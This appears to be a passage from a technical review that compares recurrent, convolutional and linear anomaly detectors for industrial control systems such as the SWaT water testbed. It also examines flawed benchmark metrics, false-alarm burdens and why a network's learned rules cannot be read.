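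*FALCON* (Sapkota, Mehdy and colleagues, 2020) uses dilated filters that are also causal, so the output at time *t* does not depend on later readings. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) combines dilated causal filters with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep stacks easier to train. *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers Using Encapsulated Accelerometers* (2025) attributes the efficiency of TCNs to parallel computation.

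The formula gives the reach of the filters alone. Many detectors add a fully connected layer after the convolutional filters, which links every remaining position in the window to the output. Such a network can use the whole window even if its filters are short, but nothing older.

### Counting the parameters

A network's parameters are the weights and constants that training adjusts. An LSTM layer with *n* units and *m* inputs has four sets of parameters, each with *n* × (*m* + *n*) weights and *n* constants. A detector for SWaT might have two LSTM layers of 64 units each and a linear output layer that forecasts all 51 channels.

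| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First LSTM layer | 4 × (64 × (51 + 64) + 64) | 29,696 |
| Second LSTM layer | 4 × (64 × (64 + 64) + 64) | 33,024 |
| Linear output | 51 × 64 + 51 | 3,315 |
| Total | | 66,035 |

This is small for a neural network. With GRU layers, the total would be about 50,000 parameters. A network with four convolutional layers, each with 64 filters of length 3, and the same linear output also has about 50,000, so neither family is inherently larger.

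A longer window adds no parameters to an LSTM, because the network uses the same weights at every time step. It does add computing time, because each step needs the result of the previous one. A convolutional layer can compute all positions in the window at once, so on a processor that does many calculations in parallel, it processes the window much faster than an LSTM.

### Four early experiments

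Filonov and colleagues' 2016 detector has the same design as the one counted above, with two stacked LSTM layers and a linear output. They simulated a plant that heats liquid in portions. Each portion circulates between a receiving tank and a heating tank until the receiving tank reaches 60 degrees, then moves to a collector tank. The simulated attacker changes the receiving tank's maximum level. The LSTM reached an F1 score of 0.872, compared with 0.706 for the best of five older statistical methods.

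This is good evidence that an LSTM can learn a cycle with several stages. It is weaker evidence about real plants, because the simulated data had no measurement noise and the published results cover only one of the four kinds of attack the team built. The LSTM's score also depended on tuning. It rose from 0.804 to 0.872 when the team changed the dropout rate, which is the share of units switched off at random during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

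In *Anomaly Detection in Cyber Physical Systems Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) on the SWaT team then tried a recurrent network on their own testbed. They trained it to forecast the readings and applied CUSUM to its errors. They also used the method to identify the sensor under attack. The experiment covered only the first of SWaT's six stages, where, according to Kravchik and Shabtai, the detector found nine of ten attacks with four false alarms.

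Kravchik and Shabtai extended the work to the whole plant in 2018 and tried many more designs. Their recurrent networks had one to ten layers and up to 2,048 units per layer, so the LSTM was a serious baseline. They also tried GRUs, LSTM encoder-decoders, several kinds of convolutional network (CNN), and CNNs feeding into LSTM layers. Some of their averaged results are below, with F1 scores based on whole attacks.

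| Network | Training time per pass | Model size | F1, stage 3 alone | F1, one network for all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 2 layers | 51 s | 275 KB | 0.850 | 0.632 |
| CNN, 4 layers | 64 s | 517 KB | 0.858 | 0.688 |
| CNN, 8 layers | 88 s | 65,842 KB | 0.918 | 0.775 |
| CNN, 4 layers, then LSTM, 3 layers | 214 s | 23,498 KB | 0.956 | 0.646 |
| LSTM, 3 layers of 256 units | 2,350 s | 15,895 KB | 0.787 | 0.626 |

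The four-layer CNN beat the LSTM on all five stages for which the paper gives results, but the combination of the two scored highest on stages 2 to 5, sometimes narrowly. Each stage has only a handful of attacks, so one more detection changes the score considerably, and differences of a few hundredths mean little.

The LSTM forecast normal data well and had one of the lowest training errors, so its weaker detection can't be explained by a failure to learn the plant's normal behaviour. It may have detected fewer anomalies because it forecast the anomalous readings too well. A lower forecasting error on normal data doesn't guarantee a better detector.

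The paper's best-known result, detecting 32 of 36 attacks, comes from combining separate CNNs for each stage. It counts every attack except the four that the detectors consistently missed. The four-layer combination had an average recall of 85%, which would be about 31 of 36. Separate networks probably did better because a single network of this size could not capture all the delayed effects of one stage on another, as Kravchik and Shabtai suggest.

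Kim, Yun and Kim (2019), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*, went back to LSTMs, using a design from machine translation. An encoder LSTM reads and summarises the first 90 seconds of a 100-second window. A decoder LSTM uses this summary and the next nine seconds of readings to forecast the last second. An attention mechanism lets the decoder draw on the encoder's hidden states from all 90 seconds, giving more weight to those most relevant to the forecast. Each stage except the last has its own network.

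The nine seconds of readings made the forecasts more accurate because the ninth reading, as Kim and colleagues note, is almost the same as the one to be forecast. But they also make it easy for the network to copy the last reading. The gap in Abdelaty and colleagues' detector avoids this problem.

Kim and colleagues detected 29 of the 36 attacks, compared with 32 for the other detector. Both detectors missed attacks 4, 13, 14 and 29. One of these targeted a valve that is not in the data, one failed because a tank was already full, one failed because safety interlocks kept the pumps off, and one left its target valve unchanged. No detector that uses only the channels could be expected to find these four, so 32 is close to the maximum. Kim and colleagues missed three more, including one that stopped two chemical pumps with little effect and one that raised a conductivity reading to 16, when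 it normally stays below 15. Both teams also chose their alarm settings with SWaT in mind, so a difference of three attacks is not enough to rank the two designs.

Recurrent and convolutional networks are both limited by what their training data contains. One of Kim and colleagues' near misses involved the standby pump in SWaT's first stage, which never ran in the training data. The LSTM learned to always forecast "off" for it and could not learn that it takes over from the main pump. A CNN trained on the same recording would have had no more information about the pump's role.

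### Hybrids and recent designs

Convolutional filters are good at picking out short local patterns, and an LSTM can in principle link events that are further apart, so many researchers have combined them. Kravchik and Shabtai put them in sequence. Sapkota and colleagues run four dilated convolutional layers and two LSTM layers side by side on the same 200-second window and merge their outputs. Unlike the four early detectors, their network trains on labelled attacks as well as normal data. It outputs the probability that the window contains an attack.

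The CNN alone missed 13 of the 36 SWaT attacks, seven of them slow manipulations, while the hybrid, which adds LSTM layers, missed nine. Sapkota and colleagues attribute the improvement to the LSTM layers, and a version with only one LSTM layer barely improved on the CNN. But they also gave the hybrid extra inputs from a wavelet transform, which splits each sensor's signal into slow and fast parts, and these inputs may account for some of the improvement.

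In *Lightweight CNN-Based Anomaly Detection for High Voltage Converter Modulators*, Cencillo, Concepción and colleagues (2026) isolated one design choice, whether a convolutional network filters over time before or after it mixes channels. Their data come from the Spallation Neutron Source, a particle accelerator in Tennessee whose power supplies each have 14 sensors on the same electrical circuit. The network has to recognise the last electrical pulse before a fault. An ordinary convolution filters over time and mixes channels in one operation. Splitting this into two steps reduced the network from 63,169 parameters to about 20,500 and allowed them to compare the two orders.

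They measured the results by the probability that a random faulty pulse scores higher than a random normal one. For faults in the magnetic flux of the transformers, filtering each channel first gave 0.894, and mixing the channels first gave 0.927. The order made almost no difference for faults that were obvious on a single channel. Mixing first also didn't help in the largest of the accelerator's four sections, and the reason is unclear. These networks trained on labelled faults, so the result may not fully apply to detectors that learn only normal operation.

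Kravchik and Shabtai's basic CNN filters each channel separately and combines the channels only in its last layer. This matters for the falsified tank level, which is anomalous only in relation to the valve, the inflow and the pump. Kravchik and Shabtai recognised the late combination as a weakness and tried adding a layer to mix the channels before filtering them.

Cencillo and colleagues also list earlier results for one section of the accelerator. On the same measure, a CNN scored 0.88, an LSTM 0.91 and a combination of the two 0.93. Their own CNN, which mixes the channels first, scored 0.933. Among networks that reconstruct a single channel, an LSTM scored 0.90 and a GRU 0.89. The differences are small and the scores come from different papers, so they give little reason to think that one family is better in general.

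Other recent work aims to make the networks small enough to run beside the process. Joshi and colleagues' LSTM has 16 units and uses ten channels, so its LSTM layer has only 1,728 parameters. It ran on an industrial controller based on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The program used about 709 MB of memory, presumably almost all for the general-purpose software around the network, since the parameters need only a few kilobytes.

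The network's F1 score of 0.98 on SWaT is not comparable with the scores above, because Joshi and colleagues labelled the data using three rules they wrote instead of the recorded attacks. One rule, for example, is that water should flow when an inlet valve is open. They trained the network to predict when a reading breaks a rule, so the score measures how well it reproduces the rules, which a program applying them directly would do perfectly. In their WADI data, about 60% of the readings are labelled anomalous, although the testbed was under attack for only a small part of the recording.

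*Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for two kinds of anomaly that earlier detectors often miss: small, brief spikes and slow rises. The detector has two LSTM branches. The seasonal branch cuts a long history into successive windows, converts each into its frequencies, and forecasts how the repeating pattern will develop. The contextual branch does the same with short, overlapping windows just before the current reading, so it can respond to sudden changes. Because the training data may contain anomalies, the software first filters out noise and replaces suspect readings with smoothed values.

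Both branches improve detection. On one of the four test sets, the F1 score was 0.910 with both, 0.856 without the contextual branch and 0.762 without the seasonal one. But the data came mostly from websites and cloud servers, with a single channel at a time, and the scoring counts a whole anomaly as detected if the detector flags any step in it. The design could still suit a water plant, although nobody has shown that it works on plant data. A tank level that stays at 700 mm breaks its usual half-hour cycle, so a seasonal branch might detect the falsified reading from the level alone, without valve or pump data.

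### Memory, cost and slow changes

An LSTM can in principle keep information indefinitely, while a CNN can use nothing older than its window. The LSTM has this advantage only if the software carries the cell state over from one window to the next, as Filonov and colleagues' does. Otherwise it is also limited to the window. To save time, training usually traces errors back only a fixed number of steps, as Kravchik and Shabtai's did, so the network gets little direct training in keeping information for longer than that.

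A CNN can get some of the missing history from its inputs. Kravchik and Shabtai improved their results slightly by adding, for each channel, the difference between the current reading and an earlier one. In a recurrent network, anomalous readings can stay in memory and affect forecasts after the plant has returned to normal.

CNNs usually train faster than recurrent networks, but the difference varies widely. In Kravchik and Shabtai's experiment, one training pass took 37 times as long for the LSTM as for the four-layer CNN. In *A Comparative Study of Detecting Anomalies in Time Series Data*, Gopali, Abri and colleagues (2021) used a laptop to compare a TCN and an LSTM, each with three hidden layers, on three SWaT sensors. The TCN took only 8% less time to train, and a single-layer LSTM took less than half as long as either. The gap evidently depends on the size of the networks and on the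 hardware.

Training time matters most to a plant that has to retrain its detector often. Kim and colleagues needed about two hours per network on a server with six high-end GPUs, and they trained each network twice to keep the better result. Sapkota and colleagues trained their hybrid in 25 minutes on eight GPUs of the same model. A plant with one ordinary workstation might choose a small CNN just to shorten training.

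Speed matters much less once the detector is in service. Kravchik and Shabtai's LSTM took 570 seconds for a test pass, and the four-layer CNN took 58. If a pass covers all 449,919 readings in the attack recording, even the LSTM needs only about a thousandth of a second per reading, and SWaT produces one reading a second. The operator would not notice the difference, especially since an alarm may require 50 or more consecutive seconds of high scores.

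Slow changes are hard for both families to detect. In one SWaT attack, the reported tank level rises by 1 mm every second. After 200 seconds it has risen by 200 mm, but each reading is only 1 mm above the last, so a network that forecasts the next second from the last few readings makes only a small error. The manipulation is obvious only if the network compares the level with much older readings or with the flows in and out of the tank. Either family can do this if its window is long enough and it combines the channels well.

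How the software turns errors into a score can also delay the alarm. Kim and colleagues raise an alarm when the larger recent errors are about six times the smaller ones. During the last attack in the recording, the error grew slowly and then fell quickly, so the score was low at the start of the attack and high only at the end. An operator relying on this score would have had little warning during the attack, even though the network's forecasts were drifting away from the readings throughout.

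## How well do these detectors work?

When researchers compare detectors under the same rules, CNNs and LSTMs do about as well as principal component analysis, a much older and simpler statistical method, and all of them are far from a perfect score. Many published results look better because even random guesses score high under a popular scoring rule, and because some test data have wrong labels or anomalies that are easy to find. The test recordings also contain far more anomalies than recordings from a working plant would, so a detector with an excellent score can still produce mostly false alarms in a control room.

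### High scores for random guesses

The usual score, F1, combines precision (here, the share of flagged seconds that are anomalous) with recall (the share of anomalous seconds that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Many researchers apply point adjustment before scoring a detector. If the detector flags even one second of an anomaly, the scoring software counts every second of that anomaly as flagged. This has some appeal, because an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating.

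But a detector that ignores the readings and flags 1% of all seconds at random has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing a 100-second attack completely. It therefore flags at least one second of the attack 63% of the time, and the software then counts all 100 seconds as detected. The table shows how this affects the score if 12% of the recording is anomalous, as in SWaT, and all attacks have the same length.

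| Scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No point adjustment | 12% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment, 100-second attacks | 90% | 63% | 0.74 |
| Point adjustment, 500-second attacks | 93% | 99% | 0.96 |

Precision rises because one lucky hit counts as 100 or 500 correct seconds, while a wrong flag still counts as a single mistake.

The same thing happens with real data. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, scored random guesses on SWaT and got an F1 of 0.963 with point adjustment, higher than that of any detector they tested. Without point adjustment, the guesses scored 0.218. A detector that flagged every second of the recording would score about the same (12% precision and 100% recall), so an unadjusted F1 of 0.22 on SWaT requires no skill.

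Point adjustment also hides detection delay. A detector that first reacts in the last second of a twelve-minute attack gets full credit for the 719 seconds it missed. The F1 of 0.910 for Zhang and colleagues' two-branch LSTM uses point adjustment, so it is not comparable with F1 scores calculated without it.

### Testing the replacement metrics

Researchers have proposed several replacements for point adjustment. One gives credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least a certain percentage of it. Another, affiliation-F1, rewards alarms for being close in time to an anomaly. A third, VUS-PR, avoids the choice of a threshold by plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. It also allows a margin around each anomaly, so an alarm that is slightly early or late still gets some credit.

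In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested eleven such metrics on the output of detectors with no skill, such as random noise. A metric failed on a series if the noise scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. In the main collection of 250 series, a single random attempt reached that threshold on 11% of the series under affiliation-F1 and on 2% under VUS-PR. By that standard, the replacements are an improvement.

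Some metrics are less reliable when someone makes many attempts and reports only the best, which Lyu considers common in machine learning. With the best of 41 attempts, noise succeeded on 98% of the series under affiliation-F1 but on only 8% under VUS-PR. Random flags can't have precision much above the share of the data that is anomalous, typically 0.34% in this collection, so repeated attempts help little under a metric based on precision.

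The data did not include SWaT, where 12% of the data is anomalous, which gives random guesses a much higher starting point. In one of the other collections, where the anomalous share was typically 10%, the best of 41 attempts succeeded on a quarter of the series even under VUS-PR. Researchers should therefore report how many attempts they made when they publish results on SWaT, whichever metric they use.

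Affiliation-F1 also does little to penalize badly timed alarms. When Lyu shifted detections away from the anomaly by up to four times its length, the score hardly fell. For a twelve-minute attack, an alarm that is 48 minutes off would score nearly as high as one raised during the attack.

### Wrong labels and easy anomalies

A sound metric is of little use if the labels are wrong. *The Elephant in the Room* lists common flaws in the test data. In some series, two spikes look alike but only one is labelled, so a detector that flags both is penalised. Some labelled stretches look no different from normal data. Some recordings end in a failure, which favours any detector that flags the last few readings, and some contain far too many anomalies.

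SWaT's labels follow the attackers' log, so they do not always match the plant's behavior. If a label ends with the attack, an alarm raised while the plant is still recovering counts as false, even though the plant is behaving abnormally. Attacks that failed or changed nothing in the data still count as anomalies, and missing them lowers a detector's score.

Sarfraz and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark. They base this partly on a personal communication from Eamonn Keogh, a critic of such datasets, which is weak evidence. Their own results are more persuasive. One of their detectors squares the scaled readings at each second, adds them up and takes the square root. It uses no earlier readings and does not model how the channels relate to each other, yet it scored an F1 of 0.782 on SWaT, slightly better than several deep networks, including one with recurrent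 layers. Most of the anomalous seconds in SWaT must therefore be fairly easy to recognise, at least when the threshold is chosen on the test data, as it was for all these detectors.

Another of their simple detectors flags any reading outside the range in the training data, much like a fixed-limit alarm. It scored only 0.231, hardly better than flagging everything, probably because of the sensor drift that Abdelaty and colleagues found.

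The score also depends on which channels a researcher keeps. Some papers on WADI use all 127 channels in its files, and others use subsets, often without giving a reason. When Sarfraz and colleagues switched from 127 channels to a commonly used set of 112, the range check's F1 rose from 0.101 to 0.465, an increase that could easily be mistaken for the result of a better detector.

An F1 score calculated over seconds gives an attack that lasts ten times as long ten times the weight, so long attacks can dominate it. Sarfraz and colleagues therefore also used a version that weights every attack equally and measures how much of each one the detector covers. On SWaT, principal component analysis scored 0.833 on the usual F1 and 0.574 on this version, while GDN, a network that represents the sensors as a graph, scored 0.810 and 0.385. The gap between the two detectors was much larger on the second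 version, so a plant operator concerned about short attacks could not choose between them on the usual F1.

### CNNs and LSTMs under the same rules

The most useful comparison is TSB-AD, the benchmark that Liu and Paparrizos present in *The Elephant in the Room*. It contains 1,070 series from 40 datasets, which four people checked for flaws, and covers 40 algorithms. Twenty-three of the algorithms ran on 180 multivariate series from 17 datasets. Liu and Paparrizos tuned each algorithm on separate series and used VUS-PR as the main measure. Some of the multivariate results are below.

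| Detector | VUS-PR, all datasets | VUS-PR, SWaT | Ordinary F1 | F1 with point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Autoencoder | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| OFA (adapted language model) | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The F1 columns are averages over all the datasets. Point adjustment roughly doubles F1 for the CNN and the LSTM and more than triples it for OFA, which makes OFA look nearly as good as the other two.

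About 5% of the data are anomalous, so random scores would get a VUS-PR of roughly 0.05. A VUS-PR of 0.31 is well above that but far below 1. The average scores of the CNN, the LSTM and principal component analysis are indistinguishable, but results differ greatly between datasets. On SWaT, the LSTM scored 0.16, close to the about 0.12 that random scores would get, while the autoencoder scored 0.58.

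LSTMs may still suit water plants, because the search for good settings covered only three window lengths. The longest was 150 readings, far less than SWaT's half-hour tank cycle. An engineer who tuned an LSTM for one plant would probably get better results. But the result shows that an LSTM with standard settings can fail on plant data, and an engineer without labelled anomalies might not notice.

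One of the 17 datasets, GHL, comes from the simulated heating plant on which Filonov and colleagues' LSTM reached an F1 of 0.872. No detector in TSB-AD had a VUS-PR above 0.07 on GHL, and the benchmark's LSTM scored 0.06. VUS-PR is stricter than F1, and Filonov and colleagues had tuned their network for this plant, but the gap is still large enough to make it unwise to rely on an early result from a single team.

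Results for the same kind of network on the same plant also vary between papers. In *AD-NEV* (2023), which does not use point adjustment, a CNN had an F1 of 0.78 on SWaT and 0.27 on WADI, and an LSTM autoencoder had 0.45 and 0.33. An LSTM detector from NASA scored 0.13 on SWaT, less than it would have scored by flagging every second of the data as anomalous.

In *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*, Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek (2026) trained five network designs on six datasets. On SWaT, a convolutional autoencoder had the best F1 score, 0.509. A plain CNN scored 0.339, and a CNN combined with an LSTM scored 0.315. On BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network, the plain CNN was best with 0.620, and the CNN-LSTM scored only 0.252. Every design scored above 0.99 on three datasets that consist mainly of network traffic, so how well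 a detector appears to work can depend heavily on the data its developers chose.

The SWaT results from Gümüş and colleagues also show why accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure. Their best network was 94.4% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 94% accurate over the whole eleven-day recording, because only about 6% of the seconds are anomalous. The proportion of anomalous seconds may be different in the last part of the recording, which they used for testing. Some caution about their results is warranted in any case, because they describe SWaT as having 51 sensors and 26 actuators, when it has 51 channels in total, and their windows cover only 20 readings.

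Gümüş and colleagues also summarise a 2022 comparison by Fung and colleagues of reconstruction-based detectors for industrial plants. According to this summary, the choice of metric fundamentally affected the results, and scores based on whole intervals suited attacks on plants better than scores based on single time steps. This fits the gap between GDN's two scores on SWaT.

Newer designs still miss many anomalies on the other testbeds. The detector in *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) had the second-best F1 among the methods compared on both WADI (0.58) and HAI (0.73). Its precision was about 90% on each, which implies that it detected about 43% of the anomalous samples in WADI and 62% in HAI.

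A small CNN now has one of the best published results on TSB-AD. In *PaAno*, Park and Kang (2026) trained a network with four convolutional layers to turn each short stretch of readings into a list of 64 numbers, so that similar stretches get similar lists. The software stores a selection of the lists from normal operation. The anomaly score is the distance between a new stretch's list and the nearest stored ones, so the network does not forecast or reconstruct readings. PaAno reached an average VUS-PR of 0.43 on the multivariate series, compared with 0.31 for the earlier CNN.

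Much of that improvement came from how Park and Kang trained and used the network. The score fell to 0.36 without the two training objectives they designed, and to 0.33 without rescaling each stretch of data separately. But the rescaling could be a disadvantage in a plant, because it removes the average level of each channel. If an attacker added a constant amount to a pH reading, the rescaled stretch would look the same. TSB-AD mixes plant data with data from heartbeats, spacecraft and servers, so the best average score doesn't guarantee the best result at a water works.

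### What a linear model can copy

Principal component analysis (PCA) is worth explaining because it does so well. It looks for a few directions in which normal readings vary together. If the flow always rises by the same amount when a valve opens, for example, one direction can describe both channels. With 51 channels, Sarfraz and colleagues kept the 30 most important directions. The software describes each new set of readings using only these, converts the description back into 51 values and measures the difference:

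*e* = (*x* − μ) − *UU*ᵀ(*x* − μ).

Here *x* is the list of readings, μ is their average in normal operation and the columns of *U* are the 30 directions. The result *e* is an error for each channel, as in an autoencoder. PCA is equivalent to a linear autoencoder, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

In one comparison, PCA, a linear method, had the best F1 score on SWaT, at 0.833, just ahead of a small network that combines a graph layer with an LSTM layer, at 0.829. On WADI with all channels, PCA scored 0.501 and the small network scored 0.439. These results led the researchers to ask whether the deep networks had learned anything that a linear model could not.

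To find out, they trained several networks as usual, then trained a linear model to reproduce the networks' outputs on the training data. They used this linear model as a detector. The F1 scores on SWaT were as follows.

| Network | Original | Linear copy |
|---|---|---|
| Graph layer with LSTM layer | 0.829 | 0.794 |
| GDN (graph network) | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| TranAD (transformer) | 0.799 | 0.800 |
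| Single transformer block | 0.787 | 0.772 |
| Single MLP-Mixer block | 0.780 | 0.770 |

The transformers in the table use attention, the mechanism behind language models, and the MLP-Mixer alternates between mixing time steps and mixing channels. The copies did about as well as the originals and flagged mostly the same data as anomalous. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that these networks in effect separate normal from anomalous data with a linear function, whatever else they have learned about forecasting.

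This is strong evidence about these five networks on two water testbeds, but weaker evidence about plain LSTMs and CNNs, which were not copied, although one of the five includes an LSTM layer. The result may also be due more to the data than to the networks. According to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021), PCA does well on SWaT because many relations between its sensors and actuators are linear. A linear copy might do much worse in a plant where flow depends on the square root of pressure, or where a reaction speeds up with temperature.

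The PCA detector also uses only one second of readings at a time. When an attacker freezes the tank level at 700 mm, the readings from any one second could come from a normal filling cycle. The anomaly is that the level doesn't change over time, so this version of PCA should miss it. The detector's high overall score suggests that such attacks make up only a small part of SWaT's anomalous seconds, which would make SWaT a poor test of memory, the reason people choose an LSTM.

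PCA can take some account of earlier readings if its input is a whole window of readings. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) tested this on SWaT. The 2021 survey lists its F1 as 0.879, about the same as the 0.873 of the paper's best autoencoder. On BATADAL, PCA and a CNN each detected seven attacks.

Simple detectors also performed very well on a simulated autoclave, a heated pressure vessel used in manufacturing, in *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods* (Sobonski and Roedig, 2024). Fluctuations in the surrounding conditions were a significant challenge. PCA is therefore a sensible first detector to try on a new plant, and a deep network should have to outperform it on that plant's own data.

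### Foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large network already trained on data from many fields. A plant could in principle use one without collecting months of data from its own normal operation. So far, such models have mostly done worse than small networks fitted to the task.

Uray and colleagues, whose TimesFM forecasts adapted to the anomalies, tried a second approach on SWaT. They passed the model's internal representation of each channel to an isolation forest, a standard method that looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest. This gave an F1 of 0.480, far below the 0.833 for PCA and the 0.829 for the small network with an LSTM layer.

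Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, tested detectors on simulated jet engines and recordings of faulty pumps. In recognising the last 30 operating cycles before engine failure, a small convolutional autoencoder reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.896, compared with 0.308 for the foundation model MOMENT, which was about 10,000 times larger. On the pump recordings, a classical method scored 0.728 and MOMENT 0.589.

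TimesFM did better on electricity meters in buildings, where it made the most accurate forecasts, but this again did not make it a clearly better detector. When Wen and Chen inserted artificial anomalies into the data, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.158, compared with 0.164 for a conventional method based on decision trees. All the models were poor at finding flat or stuck readings, the pattern a frozen tank level produces.

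A foundation model's original training data may also have included the test data. In *The Elephant in the Room*, MOMENT's VUS-PR on single-channel series fell from 0.39 to 0.14 when Liu and Paparrizos limited the test to series it had not been trained on. A conventional method fell only from 0.40 to 0.32 on the same series, so the difficulty of those series explains only part of MOMENT's decline. A plant's private recordings would also be new to the model, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to its performance there.

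These experiments mostly used the models without further training on the plant's data. Uray and colleagues point to a different foundation model, Chronos, that has performed well in other researchers' tests. *TAB* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark with 40 methods on 29 multivariate datasets, still found that foundation models performed relatively poorly. TAB's results don't always match TSB-AD's. A method that measures the distance to the nearest normal readings is among the best in TAB but 20th out of 23 in TSB-AD.

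### How many false alarms a day?

An operator can do little with a VUS-PR of 0.31. The number of alarms per shift is more informative, and it depends on the threshold. Suppose the plant sets the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of normal scores and gets one score per second. Normal operation then exceeds the threshold for about

0.0005 × 86,400 ≈ 43 seconds a day.

This assumes that normal operation has not drifted since the engineers set the threshold.

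Those 43 seconds could mean a few alarms or dozens. If each second were isolated, the operator would get 43 alarms, one every 33 minutes on average. But high scores tend to cluster. If each pump start keeps the score high for about 14 seconds, three pump starts would account for all 43 seconds and trigger three alarms.

A score that hovers around the threshold can split one disturbance into ten alarms unless the software waits before raising another. Requiring 50 consecutive high scores would remove all three pump-start alarms but delay every real alarm. The percentile alone therefore doesn't determine the operator's workload, so engineers have to run the complete detector, with its smoothing and waiting times, on normal recordings and count the alarms.

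### Why most alarms may be false

Even three false alarms a day can swamp the real ones if real anomalies are rare. If a plant has *r* anomalies a day, the detector catches a share *d* of them with one alarm each, and there are *f* false alarms a day, then the share of alarms that are true is

*r* · *d* / (*r* · *d* + *f*).

The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of anomalies.

| False alarms | One anomaly a day | One a month | One a year |
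|---|---|---|---|
| 43 a day | 2% | 0.07% | 0.006% |
| 3 a day | 23% | 1% | 0.08% |
| 1 a month | 96% | 47% | 7% |

If there is one anomaly a month and the detector raises three false alarms a day, the operator would deal with about 100 false alarms for each true one. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could raise at most about one false alarm a month, or one in nearly three million scores.

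Attacks are so frequent in test recordings that a detector's alarms seem more reliable than they would be in a plant where attacks are rare. SWaT has 36 attacks in four days. With the longest grace time that Abdelaty and colleagues tried, their detector found 28 of them and raised about one false alarm an hour, so roughly one alarm in four was true. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about one alarm in 11,000 would be true in a plant with one attack a year.

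F1 also depends on how common anomalies are. A detector with a precision of 90% and a recall of 80% on SWaT has an F1 of 0.85, about as good as the best results there. Since 12% of the seconds in SWaT are anomalous, that detector wrongly flags about 1.2% of the normal ones, or about 17 minutes a day. If only 0.1% of the seconds were anomalous, or about three-quarters of an hour a month, the same detector would have a precision of 6% and an F1 of 0.12.

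A recall of 90% may be optimistic for attacks, because attackers who know how a detector works can sometimes avoid setting it off. But anomalies also include ordinary faults, which are much more common than attacks, and some alarms that look false may point to an unnoticed worn valve or failing sensor. A plant with frequent minor faults would therefore get more useful alarms than the last column of the table suggests, if someone has time to follow them up.

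## Why can an operator not read the rule the network has learned?

An operator who gets a hundred false alarms for every true one has to decide which to follow up, and the obvious way is to ask which rule the readings broke. A trained network contains no such rule that anyone can read. An engineer can print every number in it and still be unable to state or check what links the readings to the alarm. This opacity comes mainly from how a network stores what it has learned, so publishing the software or training the staff does little to remove it. The errors on individual channels are not a reliable substitute for a reason, because a false reading on one channel can cause large errors on channels whose readings are correct.

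### A rule that people can check

For the intake tank at SWaT, the rule is short. If the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off, the level rises. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, give a version with numbers, which their software fitted to the plant's normal data:

next level = level + 0.192 · inflow − 0.197 · outflow + 0.009.

The level is in millimetres, the flows are in cubic metres an hour, and each step is one second. An engineer can check the 0.192 by measuring the tank's floor with a tape measure. A flow of one cubic metre an hour delivers 0.278 litres a second, which raises the level by 0.192 mm if the floor area is about 1.45 square metres. The outflow has nearly the same coefficient, as it should. When the level doesn't rise as it should, the engineer can also use the rule to narrow the search to the level sensor, the two flow meters and the tank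 itself.

Other rules are purely logical. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) derives two from the design of a similar tank. One requires the pump to run when the water level is high in its own tank and low in a later tank, and a second valve is open. The other, as printed, requires the inlet valve to be open when the tank's level is high, but according to the accompanying text the valve should be open when the level is low. This is presumably a mistake, and anyone who knows how a tank works can spot it in the written rule, but nobody could find it by reading a network's weights.

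Some rules are harder to find. Feng and colleagues say that rules linking several subsystems are extremely difficult for people to discover. According to Wolsing and colleagues, experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board spent months trying to derive a model of SWaT and failed. A network therefore learns some things about a plant that no one has ever written down as a rule.

### What the network holds instead

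Feng and colleagues write every forecasting detector as the same formula,

*x̂*(*t*) = *f*(*x*(*t* − *p*), …, *x*(*t* − 1), *u*(*t* − *p*), …, *u*(*t* − 1); θ),

where *x* stands for the sensor readings, *u* for the actuator states, *p* for the length of the window and θ for the parameters. Everything the detector has learned about this particular plant is in θ. In the two-layer LSTM with about 66,000 parameters, the tank level enters through 256 weights, one for each of the 64 units in each of the four sets. The forecast of the level comes out as a weighted sum of 64 hidden values plus a constant. No weight stands for the valve or for the floor area of the tank. Whatever the network has learned about the conservation of water sits in thousands of weights that also serve the other 50 channels.

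A weight's position in the network has no meaning either. If an engineer swapped two units in a layer, along with their connections, every forecast would stay the same, but the table of weights would look different. So two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values usually end up with weights that nobody could match line by line.

An operator cannot read the network's memory either. Training rewards only accurate forecasts, so a memory cell's value may rise with one tank's level and fall with another tank's acidity, a combination that operators have no name for.

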